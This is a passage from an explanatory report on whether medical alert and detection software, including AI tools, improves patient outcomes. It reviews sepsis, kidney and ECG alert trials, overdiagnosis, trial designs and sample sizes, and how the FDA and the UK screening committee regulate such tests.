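Other studies of kidney alerts give little reason to expect fewer deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but more patients had dialysis. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), 7 of 10 non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, but the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable.

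### Sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. This alert also used a simple score instead of AI. The software sent an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards began without visible alerts and switched them on in random order.

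*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 60,055 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%). Without adjustment, there was no reduction. In the alert group, 937 of 29,442 patients died (3.2%), compared with 961 of 30,613 in the other group (3.1%), according to Critical Care Reviews.

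Adjustment was necessary because more wards had alerts later in the trial, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Screened patients were more likely to have COVID-19 on admission (about 12%, compared with 5% of the others) and to have weakened immune systems. They were therefore probably sicker, so equal death rates could conceal a benefit. But the estimated size of that benefit depends heavily on whether the statistical model accounted correctly for changes over time. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for not discussing the tiny absolute difference. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital, so it missed patients who died soon after going home.

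The changes in treatment seem too small to explain the reported benefit. Critical Care Reviews gives the adjusted result as one death averted per 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in the whole group. Of the 4,299 patients with alerts on screened wards, 14.4% had intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients on wards where the alerts stayed hidden, a difference of about 330 patients. For new antibiotics, the figures were 80.8% and 72.2%, a difference of about 370 patients. If these treatments produced the whole benefit, they would have saved roughly one life for every two or three additional patients treated, which is hard to believe. Staff may also have watched the flagged patients more closely, or the adjusted estimate may be too high.

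### Heart traces and nurses' notes

The clearest evidence that an AI alert can save lives comes from a randomized trial of 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. In one group, the software warned the doctor if the patient's score was above a high threshold, which about 10% of patients exceeded. Doctors treated the other group as usual.

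Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction, so the result only just reached statistical significance. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as we would expect if the alerts caused it, and those patients also received more intensive care.

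Chance probably exaggerated one of the detailed results. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% died of heart disease in the alert group and 2.4% in the other group, which is about 2 deaths compared with 19 among roughly 800 such patients in each group. It would be extraordinary for a warning to prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths. Lin and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. Many of these researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

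In another trial, an ECG alert had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes software that checks ECGs for signs that the heart is pumping too weakly. Doctors can confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they ordered one about as often with the alerts (17.1% of patients) as without them (17.3%). Death rates were also similar (4.3% and 4.5%). Because the alerts did not lead to more scans, even very accurate predictions had little chance to help patients.

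The CONCERN system, developed at Columbia University, deliberately uses nurses' suspicions. Nurses tend to check on patients and write notes more often when they are worried, and the software uses this to estimate each patient's risk. NEJM Journal Watch reported on a trial that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. On units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one death fewer per 250 patients.

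Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. The system's signal came from nurses' concern, so it was not two days ahead of the nurses themselves. But a nurse's concern may not reach the doctor who can act on it, and software that passes it on could be useful even if it adds no new information. A reduction of about 40% is surprisingly large for a warning system, and the patients in the two groups of a 74-unit trial can differ somewhat, so another trial should check the result.

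Some hospitals send alerts to a rapid response team instead of the patient's usual doctor. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals where Epic's more general deterioration score alerted these teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. That is a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Other changes in care may explain some of the remaining 18%.

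### False alarms and needless antibiotics

Staff who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them, including the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. At the Michigan hospital in Wong and colleagues' study, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases would have flagged about 800 patients with sepsis in four months and 5,300 without it, or 44 a day. Many patients would have triggered several alerts. Across the four health systems, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, but this doesn't reduce the number of patients flagged by mistake.

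Trials can miss some of the harm from alert fatigue. In the kidney trial, the software recorded 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, or about 38 per patient. The same doctors treated patients with and without visible alerts. If the interruptions left them less time for everyone, both groups would have suffered, and comparing the groups would not have revealed that harm.

Sepsis alerts can also produce something close to overdiagnosis. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration. An alert leads the doctor to order a culture and give antibiotics just in case, and the patient recovers with fluids. Under the research definition, the culture and antibiotics count as a suspected infection, and a suspected infection with worsening organ function counts as sepsis. The alert becomes a true positive because the doctor responded to it, much as an overdiagnosed cancer makes a screening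 test look more accurate. This probably didn't happen often in the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, where sepsis diagnoses did not rise after the second Epic model was introduced, although those hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

Needless antibiotics can cause side effects and allow *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, to multiply in the gut. In SCREEN, the odds of this infection were 30% higher with alerts, or about 40 extra cases. The odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, or about 200 extra patients, though some may have needed it only because they survived longer. But fewer patients acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics, and both groups had almost the same number of days without antibiotics. If the adjusted reduction in deaths is real, it outweighs the infections.

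### Why some alerts help

An alert can only help if staff can respond effectively. Doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, which may be why recognising it more often didn't help. The same research group later tested alerts that gave doctors something specific to do, by flagging any drug a patient was taking that could worsen the kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that in a randomised trial with more than 5,000 patients, the alerts led doctors to stop these drugs more often, and outcomes improved in a subgroup of patients. Benefits in a subgroup can easily be due to chance, but the alerts at least led doctors to do something that could plausibly help.

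The alert also has to come early enough to help. Yang and colleagues note that creatinine can rise hours or days after the kidneys begin to fail, so even an instant alert based on it may be late. And the alert must suggest something the staff are not already doing. How long an alert comes before staff recognize the problem is therefore more informative than how long it comes before the event, although neither measure shows whether patients benefit.

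MetroHealth had 103,818 visits in about a year, and patients developed sepsis in 1,850 of them. By a rough calculation, if the second Epic model warned doctors about 60% of these patients 3.2 hours before they would have recognised the sepsis, if doctors always acted at once, and if treating sepsis an hour earlier really cut mortality by 4%, the alerts would prevent about 12 of the 100 or so deaths among the flagged patients. Doctors would also have to check about 4,400 patients who did not have sepsis. This may well be worthwhile, since checking a patient can take minutes, but the estimate of deaths prevented is optimistic. The link between delay and death comes from observational research, and patients whose treatment is delayed may differ in other ways.

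Some of the trials now under way will not show whether these warnings help patients, because their primary outcomes are again proxies. One, which began in February 2026 and aims to include 150,000 patients, will measure how soon staff check vital signs after a risk score rises, according to Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials. Another, SEPTIC, compares sending sepsis alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, to both and to neither. It mainly measures whether treatment starts sooner in the emergency department, according to Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*. The kidney alerts led to slightly more tests and treatment, but patients did no better.

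## Which trial designs show whether detection helps patients?

Whether a study can reveal overdiagnosis depends mainly on its design. The table ranks six common designs by how much they can show about patients.

| Design | What it shows | How overdiagnosis appears |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy study: software scores old cases with known diagnoses | How well the scores match the labels | As true positives, which raise sensitivity |
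| Paired reading: software and doctors read the same new cases | Which cases each finds and the other misses | As extra cancers found |
| Back-to-back examination: each patient has two examinations in a row, one of them with software | How many lesions each examination misses | As lesions the other examination missed |
| Randomised trial counting detections | How many more people are diagnosed | As part of a surplus that also includes useful early detection |
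| Randomised trial counting interval or late-stage disease | Whether fewer dangerous cancers surface later | Not at all, unless researchers also count all diagnoses |
| Randomised trial counting deaths and harms | Whether people live longer or in better health | As harm from needless treatment, and as a lasting surplus if researchers also count diagnoses |

In paired reading and back-to-back examination, doctors usually investigate and treat anything that either method finds, so nobody learns how many of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms. Finding that out requires a comparison group in which such cancers stay undetected, and randomisation is the most reliable way to create one.

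A randomised trial of a test also covers everything that follows from the result. In *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) point out that if patients do no better, the trial can't show whether the test was too inaccurate, doctors used the results badly or the treatment didn't work. Researchers can narrow down the cause by recording what doctors did after each result.

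### Measuring overdiagnosis

To measure overdiagnosis in a randomised trial, researchers count diagnoses among everyone randomised, including people who never took the test. They then give both groups the same testing and keep counting. Cancers like those the test found early should gradually appear in the comparison group, so the tested group's surplus of diagnoses shrinks. Any surplus that remains after the longest lead times have passed is overdiagnosis. Baker calls this a stop-screen trial.

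CAP, the British trial of a single PSA test, shows how much the length of follow-up matters. Brentnall and colleagues calculated the surplus as

(share diagnosed in the invited group − share diagnosed in the control group) / share with a cancer found by the test.

Five years after the test, the surplus was about 80% of the cancers the test had found. It fell to about 40% after ten years and 11.7% after fifteen, and may still be shrinking. Treating the five-year surplus as overdiagnosis would have overstated overdiagnosis about sevenfold. Brentnall and colleagues expect the surplus in ERSPC, the European trial of repeated PSA tests, to fall further because the median follow-up after the last test was only eight years.

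Breast cancer screening requires shorter follow-up. *Balancing harms and benefits of service mammography screening programs* recommends waiting at least five years after screening ends, and cites an estimate that about 90% of the compensating fall in diagnoses has happened by then.

In a trial in Mumbai, health workers examined women's breasts by hand every two years, for four rounds. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* (Mittra, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) reports 198 breast cancers in the screened group and 151 in the control group when screening ended. After a median of 18 years, the totals were 640 and 655. The surplus of 47 had disappeared, as expected if screening had only brought diagnoses forward. Mittra and colleagues' conclusion that there was no overdiagnosis is too strong, because the confidence interval extends to 9% more cancers in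 the screened group, or about 59. All 47 could therefore have been overdiagnosed, with the excess hidden by chance.

Testing the control group can hide overdiagnosis too. Suppose screening leads to 30 extra diagnoses, of which 15 are cancers found early and 15 are overdiagnoses. If the control group is never tested, the 15 early cancers surface there over the years, and the surplus in the screened group falls to 15, which is the true number of overdiagnoses. But suppose the researchers offer everyone in the control group one test when the trial ends. That group also has about 15 harmless cancers, and if the test finds 12 of them, the surplus eventually falls to 3. Overdiagnosis then affects 27 people across the two groups, but the difference between the groups shows only 3.

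This seems to have happened in trials of mammography. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* (Martinez-Alonso, Vilaprinyo and colleagues, 2010) cites a review of eight such trials. In recent trials that never offered the control group screening, a surplus remained after many years, but the review found no evidence of overdiagnosis in those that did offer it.

Testing the control group at the end of a trial can also help show whether some cancers regress. Martinez-Alonso and colleagues describe a Norwegian study that compared women screened repeatedly over six years with women invited to a single mammogram at the end. The repeatedly screened women still had 22% more invasive cancers. The Norwegian researchers suggested that some cancers in the other group had disappeared before the mammogram, although a single mammogram may also miss cancers that repeated ones would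 catch.

Some people in the control group will arrange tests for themselves. In CAP, an estimated 10% to 15% of control men had a PSA test within ten years, compared with about 36% of invited men who took the trial's test. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that, in the most extreme case, correcting for this would raise the estimate of overdiagnosis from 11.7% to 20.1%.

### How many people a trial needs

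Planners usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

| | Detections | Deaths from the disease |
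|---|---|---|
| Rates per 1,000 people | 6.4 and 5.0 | 3.6 and 4.0 |
| Difference per 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| People needed per group | about 45,400 | about 371,400 |

The detection rates are close to those in MASAI, which had about 53,000 women per group. Confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take a trial with eight times as many people as confirming the rise in detection. The main reason is that the difference in deaths is 3.5 times smaller, and the required number of people is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

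Many past trials were too small by this standard. *UKCTOCS update* lists a mammography trial in Edinburgh with 54,654 women. The trial estimated an 18% reduction in breast cancer deaths, with a confidence interval from a 39% reduction to an 11% increase.

Overdiagnosis can be even harder to measure than deaths, because researchers have to find a small surplus among a large number of ordinary diagnoses. Baker estimated that 49% of the cancers found by screening in the Mayo Lung Project were overdiagnosed, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 10%.

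### Randomising only the disagreements

If AI and a radiologist agree about a mammogram, the woman will receive the same care whichever of them her doctors follow. Her outcome therefore adds nothing to the comparison except noise. Researchers can instead apply both methods to everyone and randomise only the people on whom they disagree, half to care based on the AI's result and half to care based on the radiologist's. Hot and colleagues show that

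effect among disagreements = effect among everyone / share of people with a disagreement.

Suppose AI and radiologists disagree about 2% of people, and a quarter of the deaths occur in that 2%. The reduction from 4.0 to 3.6 deaths per 1,000 people overall would then be a reduction from 50 to 30 per 1,000 in that group. A trial that enrolled only people in that group would need about 1,500 per arm. To find them, researchers would have to have both AI and radiologists read the mammograms of about 150,000 people, while an ordinary trial would need 743,000 participants.

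This design could also measure overdiagnosis among the cases that only the AI flags, provided that people assigned to the radiologist's negative result have no extra tests. Researchers could separately analyse the cases that only the radiologist flags. They might find, for example, that when the AI and radiologist disagree, doctors should follow the AI's negative results but not its positive ones.

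The saving is possible only if both tests are safe and practical for everyone, neither affects the other, and doctors follow the assigned result, which may be hard to ensure. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that staff who know about a disagreement may treat the patient differently, and that patients may be less willing to take part. Some doctors would surely hesitate to ignore an AI alarm when the patient has been randomly assigned to the other test's result.

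Hot and colleagues give the example of FOAM, a study of two tests that check whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. The researchers planned to give both tests to 1,163 women with fertility problems, randomise those with conflicting results and count pregnancies over the next year. Planners of such trials rarely know how patients with conflicting results will fare, so *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* proposes a way to revise the number of participants during the trial.

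### Revealing results for only half the participants

Another approach is to test everyone but reveal the results for a randomly chosen half. Hot and colleagues describe such a trial in 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. All the women had an ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the umbilical cord, but doctors saw the results for only half of them. If a result they saw was normal, doctors were strongly urged not to admit the woman to hospital for suspected slow growth. The software in the kidney-alert trial similarly recorded half of its alerts without showing them.

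When a screening test uses blood, researchers can store the control group's samples and test them years later. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* (Sasieni and Brentnall, 2024) compares three ways to analyse such a trial. The usual way is to count all cancer deaths in both groups. But screening can't help people who test negative, so their deaths only add noise. The second way removes that noise by testing the stored samples of people who died and counting only deaths after a positive sample. The third is to test every stored sample and compare only the people who were positive. The table shows how many participants each group would need in two of the paper's scenarios for a multi-cancer blood test, with 90% power.

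| Analysis | To detect 7% fewer cancer deaths | To detect overdiagnosis (4% more diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths or diagnoses | 208,856 | 558,784 |
| Only deaths or diagnoses in people with a positive sample | 73,879 | 108,915 |
| Only people with a positive sample | 61,255 | 51,288 |

NHS-Galleri plans to count deaths among people whose samples test positive. Sasieni and Brentnall estimate that this will require testing about 2,500 stored samples instead of all 200,000 or so. At the commercial price of $945 a test, that would cost about $2.4 million instead of $189 million. A trial of screening for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause stomach cancer, has used the same approach.

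These analyses assume that storage doesn't change the results and that both groups provide samples equally often. NHS-Galleri helped to keep sampling equal by randomising people after their first blood sample and telling them their group only if they tested positive. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025) describes it as the first double-blind trial of cancer screening. Researchers who test all the stored samples must also decide whether to tell people about a positive result that is several years old.

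Scans suit this design particularly well, because digital images don't deteriorate and running software on them costs little. Researchers could therefore analyse the whole control group without spending $189 million.

### Rollouts, registries and silent running

Hospitals often install software for a whole department at once, so it can be easier to randomise hospitals or districts than patients. This also prevents doctors from applying what they learn from the software to patients in the control group. However, people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less information. The required number of participants grows by the factor

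1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how much more alike they are than people from different clusters. The Mumbai trial had about 7,500 women in each of 20 clusters. Its planners put ρ at only 0.00014, but that was enough to double the number of women they needed. With clusters like these, the trial of deaths in the table above would need about 750,000 people per group.

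*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in palliative care, recommends following the example of a cluster-randomised trial that tested an AI tool for referring patients to specialists. The trial measured consultations and readmissions instead of the tool's accuracy.

A stepped-wedge trial, like the Saudi one of sepsis alerts, suits hospitals that have already decided to adopt the software. The design works best for outcomes that occur within weeks. It is a poor way to measure overdiagnosis in screening because no untested group remains once the last site has switched, just as none remains when the controls in an ordinary trial are tested at the end.

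Long follow-up is much cheaper if researchers can use national records. CAP used them to follow more than 400,000 men, with complete data for at least 97% of each group. NHS-Galleri also relies on routine NHS data, which should reduce the number of participants lost to follow-up, according to its design paper (2022). In Mumbai, by contrast, social workers had to visit women's homes every two years. Registries record diagnoses and deaths well, but researchers usually have to ask patients about harms such as incontinence or anxiety.

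Before launching software, a hospital can run it silently, so that it scores real patients but nobody sees the scores. This shows how accurate the software is on the hospital's own patients, how many alarms it would raise and whether those alarms would come before doctors act. It can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores.

Silent running can't measure overdiagnosis either. The software doesn't confirm who has cancer, so a harmless tumour that it flags looks just like a false positive. Brentnall and colleagues say that to measure overdiagnosis directly, doctors would have to test men, confirm which of them had prostate cancer, withhold the results, and wait to see who died without otherwise being diagnosed. They call such a study unethical and impractical.

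### Which deaths to count

Researchers can count deaths from the disease or deaths from any cause. Counting deaths from any cause captures those due to treatment and avoids having to decide why each person died. But screening for one disease changes the total very little, as in ERSPC. If 100 of every 1,000 participants would die during a trial without screening, and screening prevents 0.4 of those deaths, detecting the difference would take about 8.8 million people per group by the formula above.

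The Mumbai results show how noisy all-cause mortality can be. Breast cancer killed 213 women in the screened group and 251 in the control group, a difference of 38 that could be due to chance. Deaths from all causes numbered 11,261 and 11,853. Preventing 38 breast cancer deaths can't account for 592 fewer deaths overall, so most of that difference must come from chance or from other differences between the districts. The confidence interval for all-cause mortality runs from a 19% reduction to a 10% increase.

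Counting only deaths from the disease requires many fewer participants than counting all deaths, but someone has to assign a cause to each death. In the Mumbai trial, two experts did this without knowing which group the woman was in, and a third reviewed the record if they disagreed. They still couldn't determine the cause for 40 women, slightly more than the difference between the groups in deaths from the disease. Doctors may also attribute a death after cancer surgery to a heart attack, which would make screening look safer than it is.

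For screening trials, the best compromise is probably to use deaths from the disease as the main outcome, separately count deaths that occur soon after tests or treatment, and report deaths from any cause as a check. Trials of hospital alerts can use deaths from any cause as their main outcome, as the Taiwanese ECG trial did.

### When the software changes before the trial ends

Developers may release several new versions of a program before a ten-year trial has results. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal list five screening trials whose results on deaths each took at least 15 years to publish. They argue that both the test and the treatment have usually changed by then. For instance, the disappointing trials of chest X-rays did not show whether CT could prevent lung cancer deaths.

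A benefit found in a trial is evidence only for the particular combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains. For this reason, CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, includes the software version in its list of items to report.

Some of a trial's findings still apply after the software it tested is replaced. If a trial shows that treating small lung tumours prevents deaths, that finding remains useful when a better program detects the same tumours. Webb and colleagues give an example from bowel screening. Trials had shown that an older stool test reduced deaths, and health services later replaced it with a newer one without repeating those trials. More people took the newer test, and a higher share of its positive results turned out to be cancer or advanced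 adenomas. This reasoning is weaker when new software finds smaller or subtler abnormalities, because the old trial didn't show that treating those helps.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) notes that AI risk models affect patients only through people's decisions, and that researchers can run a new version of a model on data from an earlier trial. If the old and new versions would have given a patient the same result, that patient's outcome is evidence about both. Researchers then need new participants mainly where the versions disagree. This assumes that doctors would still respond to the result in the same way, and that treatment hasn't changed much.

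Baker proposes a method for estimating overdiagnosis in cancers that have no other screening test. It needs only two yearly tests of people with a wide range of ages, and no control group. If a programme tests people every year from 50 to 70, anyone who has a detectable cancer at 70 will have been diagnosed by then, and first-time tests of 70-year-olds show how many such people there are. Subtracting those whose cancers would later have caused symptoms leaves the overdiagnosed. Nobody knows how long the cancers would take to cause symptoms, so Baker repeats the calculation for a range of plausible times. The method is quick, but it depends on assumptions that only long follow-up can check.

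Delays in introducing screening can also lead to avoidable deaths. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal point out that two trials had shown by 1996 that stool tests reduce bowel cancer deaths, but England's programme began only in 2006 and didn't reach everyone until 2010. They estimate that starting ten years earlier would have prevented about 20,000 deaths. Because this delay came after the trials had reported their results on deaths, it is a good argument for acting faster on such results, but it doesn't show that health services should act without them.

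### What AI trials measure

Most trials of medical AI still measure detection. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials and found that 70 (81%) reported success on their main outcome, mostly in how much doctors detected or how accurately. This success rate is less surprising than it would be if the trials had measured deaths, because the software is trained to detect disease.

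Evidence on patient outcomes is even scarcer for cancer software. *A rapid review exploring the effectiveness of artificial intelligence for cancer diagnosis* (Wale, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) covered 28 studies, published up to June 2023, of established models for breast, lung and prostate cancer. All measured diagnostic accuracy, and none reported patient outcomes or harms. The review predates MASAI's data on interval cancers.

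More recent reviews of other fields found much the same. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in local clinics. Three measured only technical accuracy, 13 measured steps in care such as the time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did in response. None measured patients' health, although one study had more than 30,000 participants.

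*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (2026) describes two randomised trials that counted new diagnoses. Software that checks ECGs for signs of a weak heart raised the share of patients with a new diagnosis from 1.6% to 2.1%. Software that estimates dementia risk from health records did not increase diagnoses by itself, but adding a patient questionnaire raised the share from 12.4% to 15.4%. These counts don't measure whether diagnosis helped the additional patients.

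Heart disease trials are a partial exception. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025), their main outcomes include deaths and hospital admissions as well as early diagnosis, but none of the trials asked patients about their symptoms or quality of life. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that AI systems "demonstrably change what clinicians do", but there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

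Many of the trials also have weaknesses that matter more when the outcome is detection. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026) reviewed trials of AI-based digital health tools. In 64% of them, both staff and participants knew who was using the AI, and only 29% took place at more than one centre. As in the colonoscopy trials, knowing this may affect how much doctors find, but it is much less likely to change how many patients die.

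## What evidence do regulators and screening committees require?

A company can lawfully sell a medical AI product without having shown that it helps patients. Different bodies decide whether a company may sell a product, whether a health service should offer a test to everyone eligible, and whether an insurer should pay for it. These bodies ask for different evidence, but people often confuse the first decision with the other two.

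| Decision | Who decides | What can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of detection software in the US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Evidence of accuracy, and equivalence to a product already on sale |
| Sale of a test that one laboratory designs and runs in the US | The company, under federal laboratory rules | Evidence that the laboratory runs the test reliably |
| Adoption by a UK screening programme | Ministers, on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee | Evidence of more good than harm at reasonable cost |
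| Recommendation in the US | US Preventive Services Task Force | Evidence of more good than harm, whatever the cost |
| Payment by Medicare for a multi-cancer test | Medicare officials, within limits set by Congress | FDA approval and a separate coverage decision |

### Permission to sell detection software

Most detection software reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which roughly means that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

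The FDA's guidance for manufacturers describes two kinds of test. In a standalone test, the manufacturer runs the software on scans with known diagnoses and measures its accuracy. In a reader study, doctors read scans with and without the software. For some products, including software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the manufacturer must show that doctors read scans more accurately with the software.

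The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run a reader study. In one design, doctors read half the scans with the software and half without, wait at least four weeks so that they forget the images, and then swap. The FDA recommends AUROC or a similar measure as the main result, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary ones. The reference standard is whether the abnormality is present, according to a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of clinicians, so detecting an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a true positive.

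Developers may use archived scans and include far more cancers than doctors would normally see. Otherwise, if 5 in 1,000 women at a screening have breast cancer, a study of 150 cancers would require about 30,000 women. But the FDA acknowledges that doctors may read scans differently when they expect many cancers and know that no patient's care depends on their answers. Developers may instead run a randomised trial in ordinary practice, but they aren't required to.

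Under American regulations, a device is effective if it provides "clinically significant results" for a significant portion of the people it is meant for. That could mean longer or healthier lives, but for detection software the FDA accepts better accuracy. The FDA also recommends reporting results by characteristics such as the size and type of lesion, which could reveal that the software mostly helps doctors find tiny abnormalities. However, the study doesn't have to be large enough to give reliable results for each group unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that group.

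The equivalence rule lets this gap persist. If the FDA cleared the first product of its kind based on its accuracy, the maker of a later product can compare the new product with the first, and neither company has to measure its product's effect on patients' health. New kinds of product can also reach the market without such evidence, as Clairity Breast did with evidence about how well it predicts diagnoses.

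In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software. Under the proposal, described by Carey in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company that had already obtained one clearance could release similar products without a new review if it monitored them after release. Rubrum argued that the American process was too slow for AI and that hospitals in other countries had access to more AI tools.

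The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. For one type of product, every application it cleared over several years had first been on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective. Carey reports that the FDA said a doctor looking at a screening mammogram can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Even a biopsy wouldn't reveal overdiagnosis.

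RSNA, a society of radiologists, also opposed the exemption. It noted that most imaging models learn from retrospective data alone and that prospective trials are still relatively scarce. By refusing the exemption, the FDA keeps the review of accuracy but adds no requirement to measure patient outcomes.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide evidence of clinical benefit, but they can meet this requirement by showing that their software helps doctors make accurate diagnoses. The regulation defines clinical benefit to include outcomes related to diagnosis and improvements in how doctors manage patients. Diagnostic software generally also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check devices. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight, but doesn't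 require trials that measure mortality.

### A blood test on sale since 2021

Galleri, GRAIL's multi-cancer blood test, reached American patients without any FDA decision. GRAIL sells it as a laboratory-developed test, which a company designs and runs in its own laboratory. Doctors can also order Abbott's Cancerguard as a laboratory-developed test, according to a wire story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. The federal rules for such laboratories mainly concern how well they perform tests. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring laboratory-developed tests under its own review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

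RTTNews' *Grail submits FDA premarket approval application for the Galleri MCED test* reports that GRAIL had sold about 420,000 tests by the end of September 2025. If positive results were as common and as accurate as in NHS-Galleri, about 3,800 of those tests were positive, including about 1,800 false positives.

GRAIL applied for FDA approval of Galleri, its multi-cancer early detection test, in January 2026, using a stricter procedure than 510(k). A panel of outside advisers considered the application on 23 September. According to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), the panel voted 10 to 0 that the test was safe, 6 to 4 that it was effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

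The FDA will not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026), so these votes don't mean that most of the advisers thought the test saves lives. The article also reports that the panel wanted GRAIL to stop claiming "early" detection. AP's *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the advisers warned it was far from clear how well the technology works.

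GRAIL bases its case largely on detection. It says that adding Galleri to standard care increased the number of cancers found by screening roughly four- to sevenfold in its studies. In NHS-Galleri, however, the total number of people diagnosed with cancer was only 7% higher in the tested group. The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers, and MedTech Dive reports that GRAIL expects approval in early 2027.

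### What the UK committee asks for

The UK National Screening Committee advises the governments of the four UK countries on whether to start, change or stop screening programmes. It faces a harder question than the FDA because a programme invites large numbers of healthy people who did not ask for a test. The committee recommends screening only if published, peer-reviewed evidence shows that it will do more good than harm at a reasonable cost (UK National Screening Committee, *Assessing the evidence for using multi-cancer early detection tests in screening*, 2023).

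Evidence that a test reduces deaths may not be enough for a screening committee to recommend it. PSA testing reduced prostate cancer deaths in the ERSPC trial, but in March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee again decided against offering it to men in general. *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) describes the model behind this decision. The model simulated modern care, with an MRI scan before any biopsy and monitoring for some patients. The committee concluded that screening would probably do more harm than good, mainly because treatment would cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction in men who did not need it.

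It did recommend a PSA test every two years, from age 45 to 61, for men who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. For Black men without such a variant, it said there were too few data to tell. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations had responded to the draft recommendation, and many members of the public wanted screening for all men. According to the minutes, respondents often thought overdiagnosis was an assumption of the model, but it was a result of the model.

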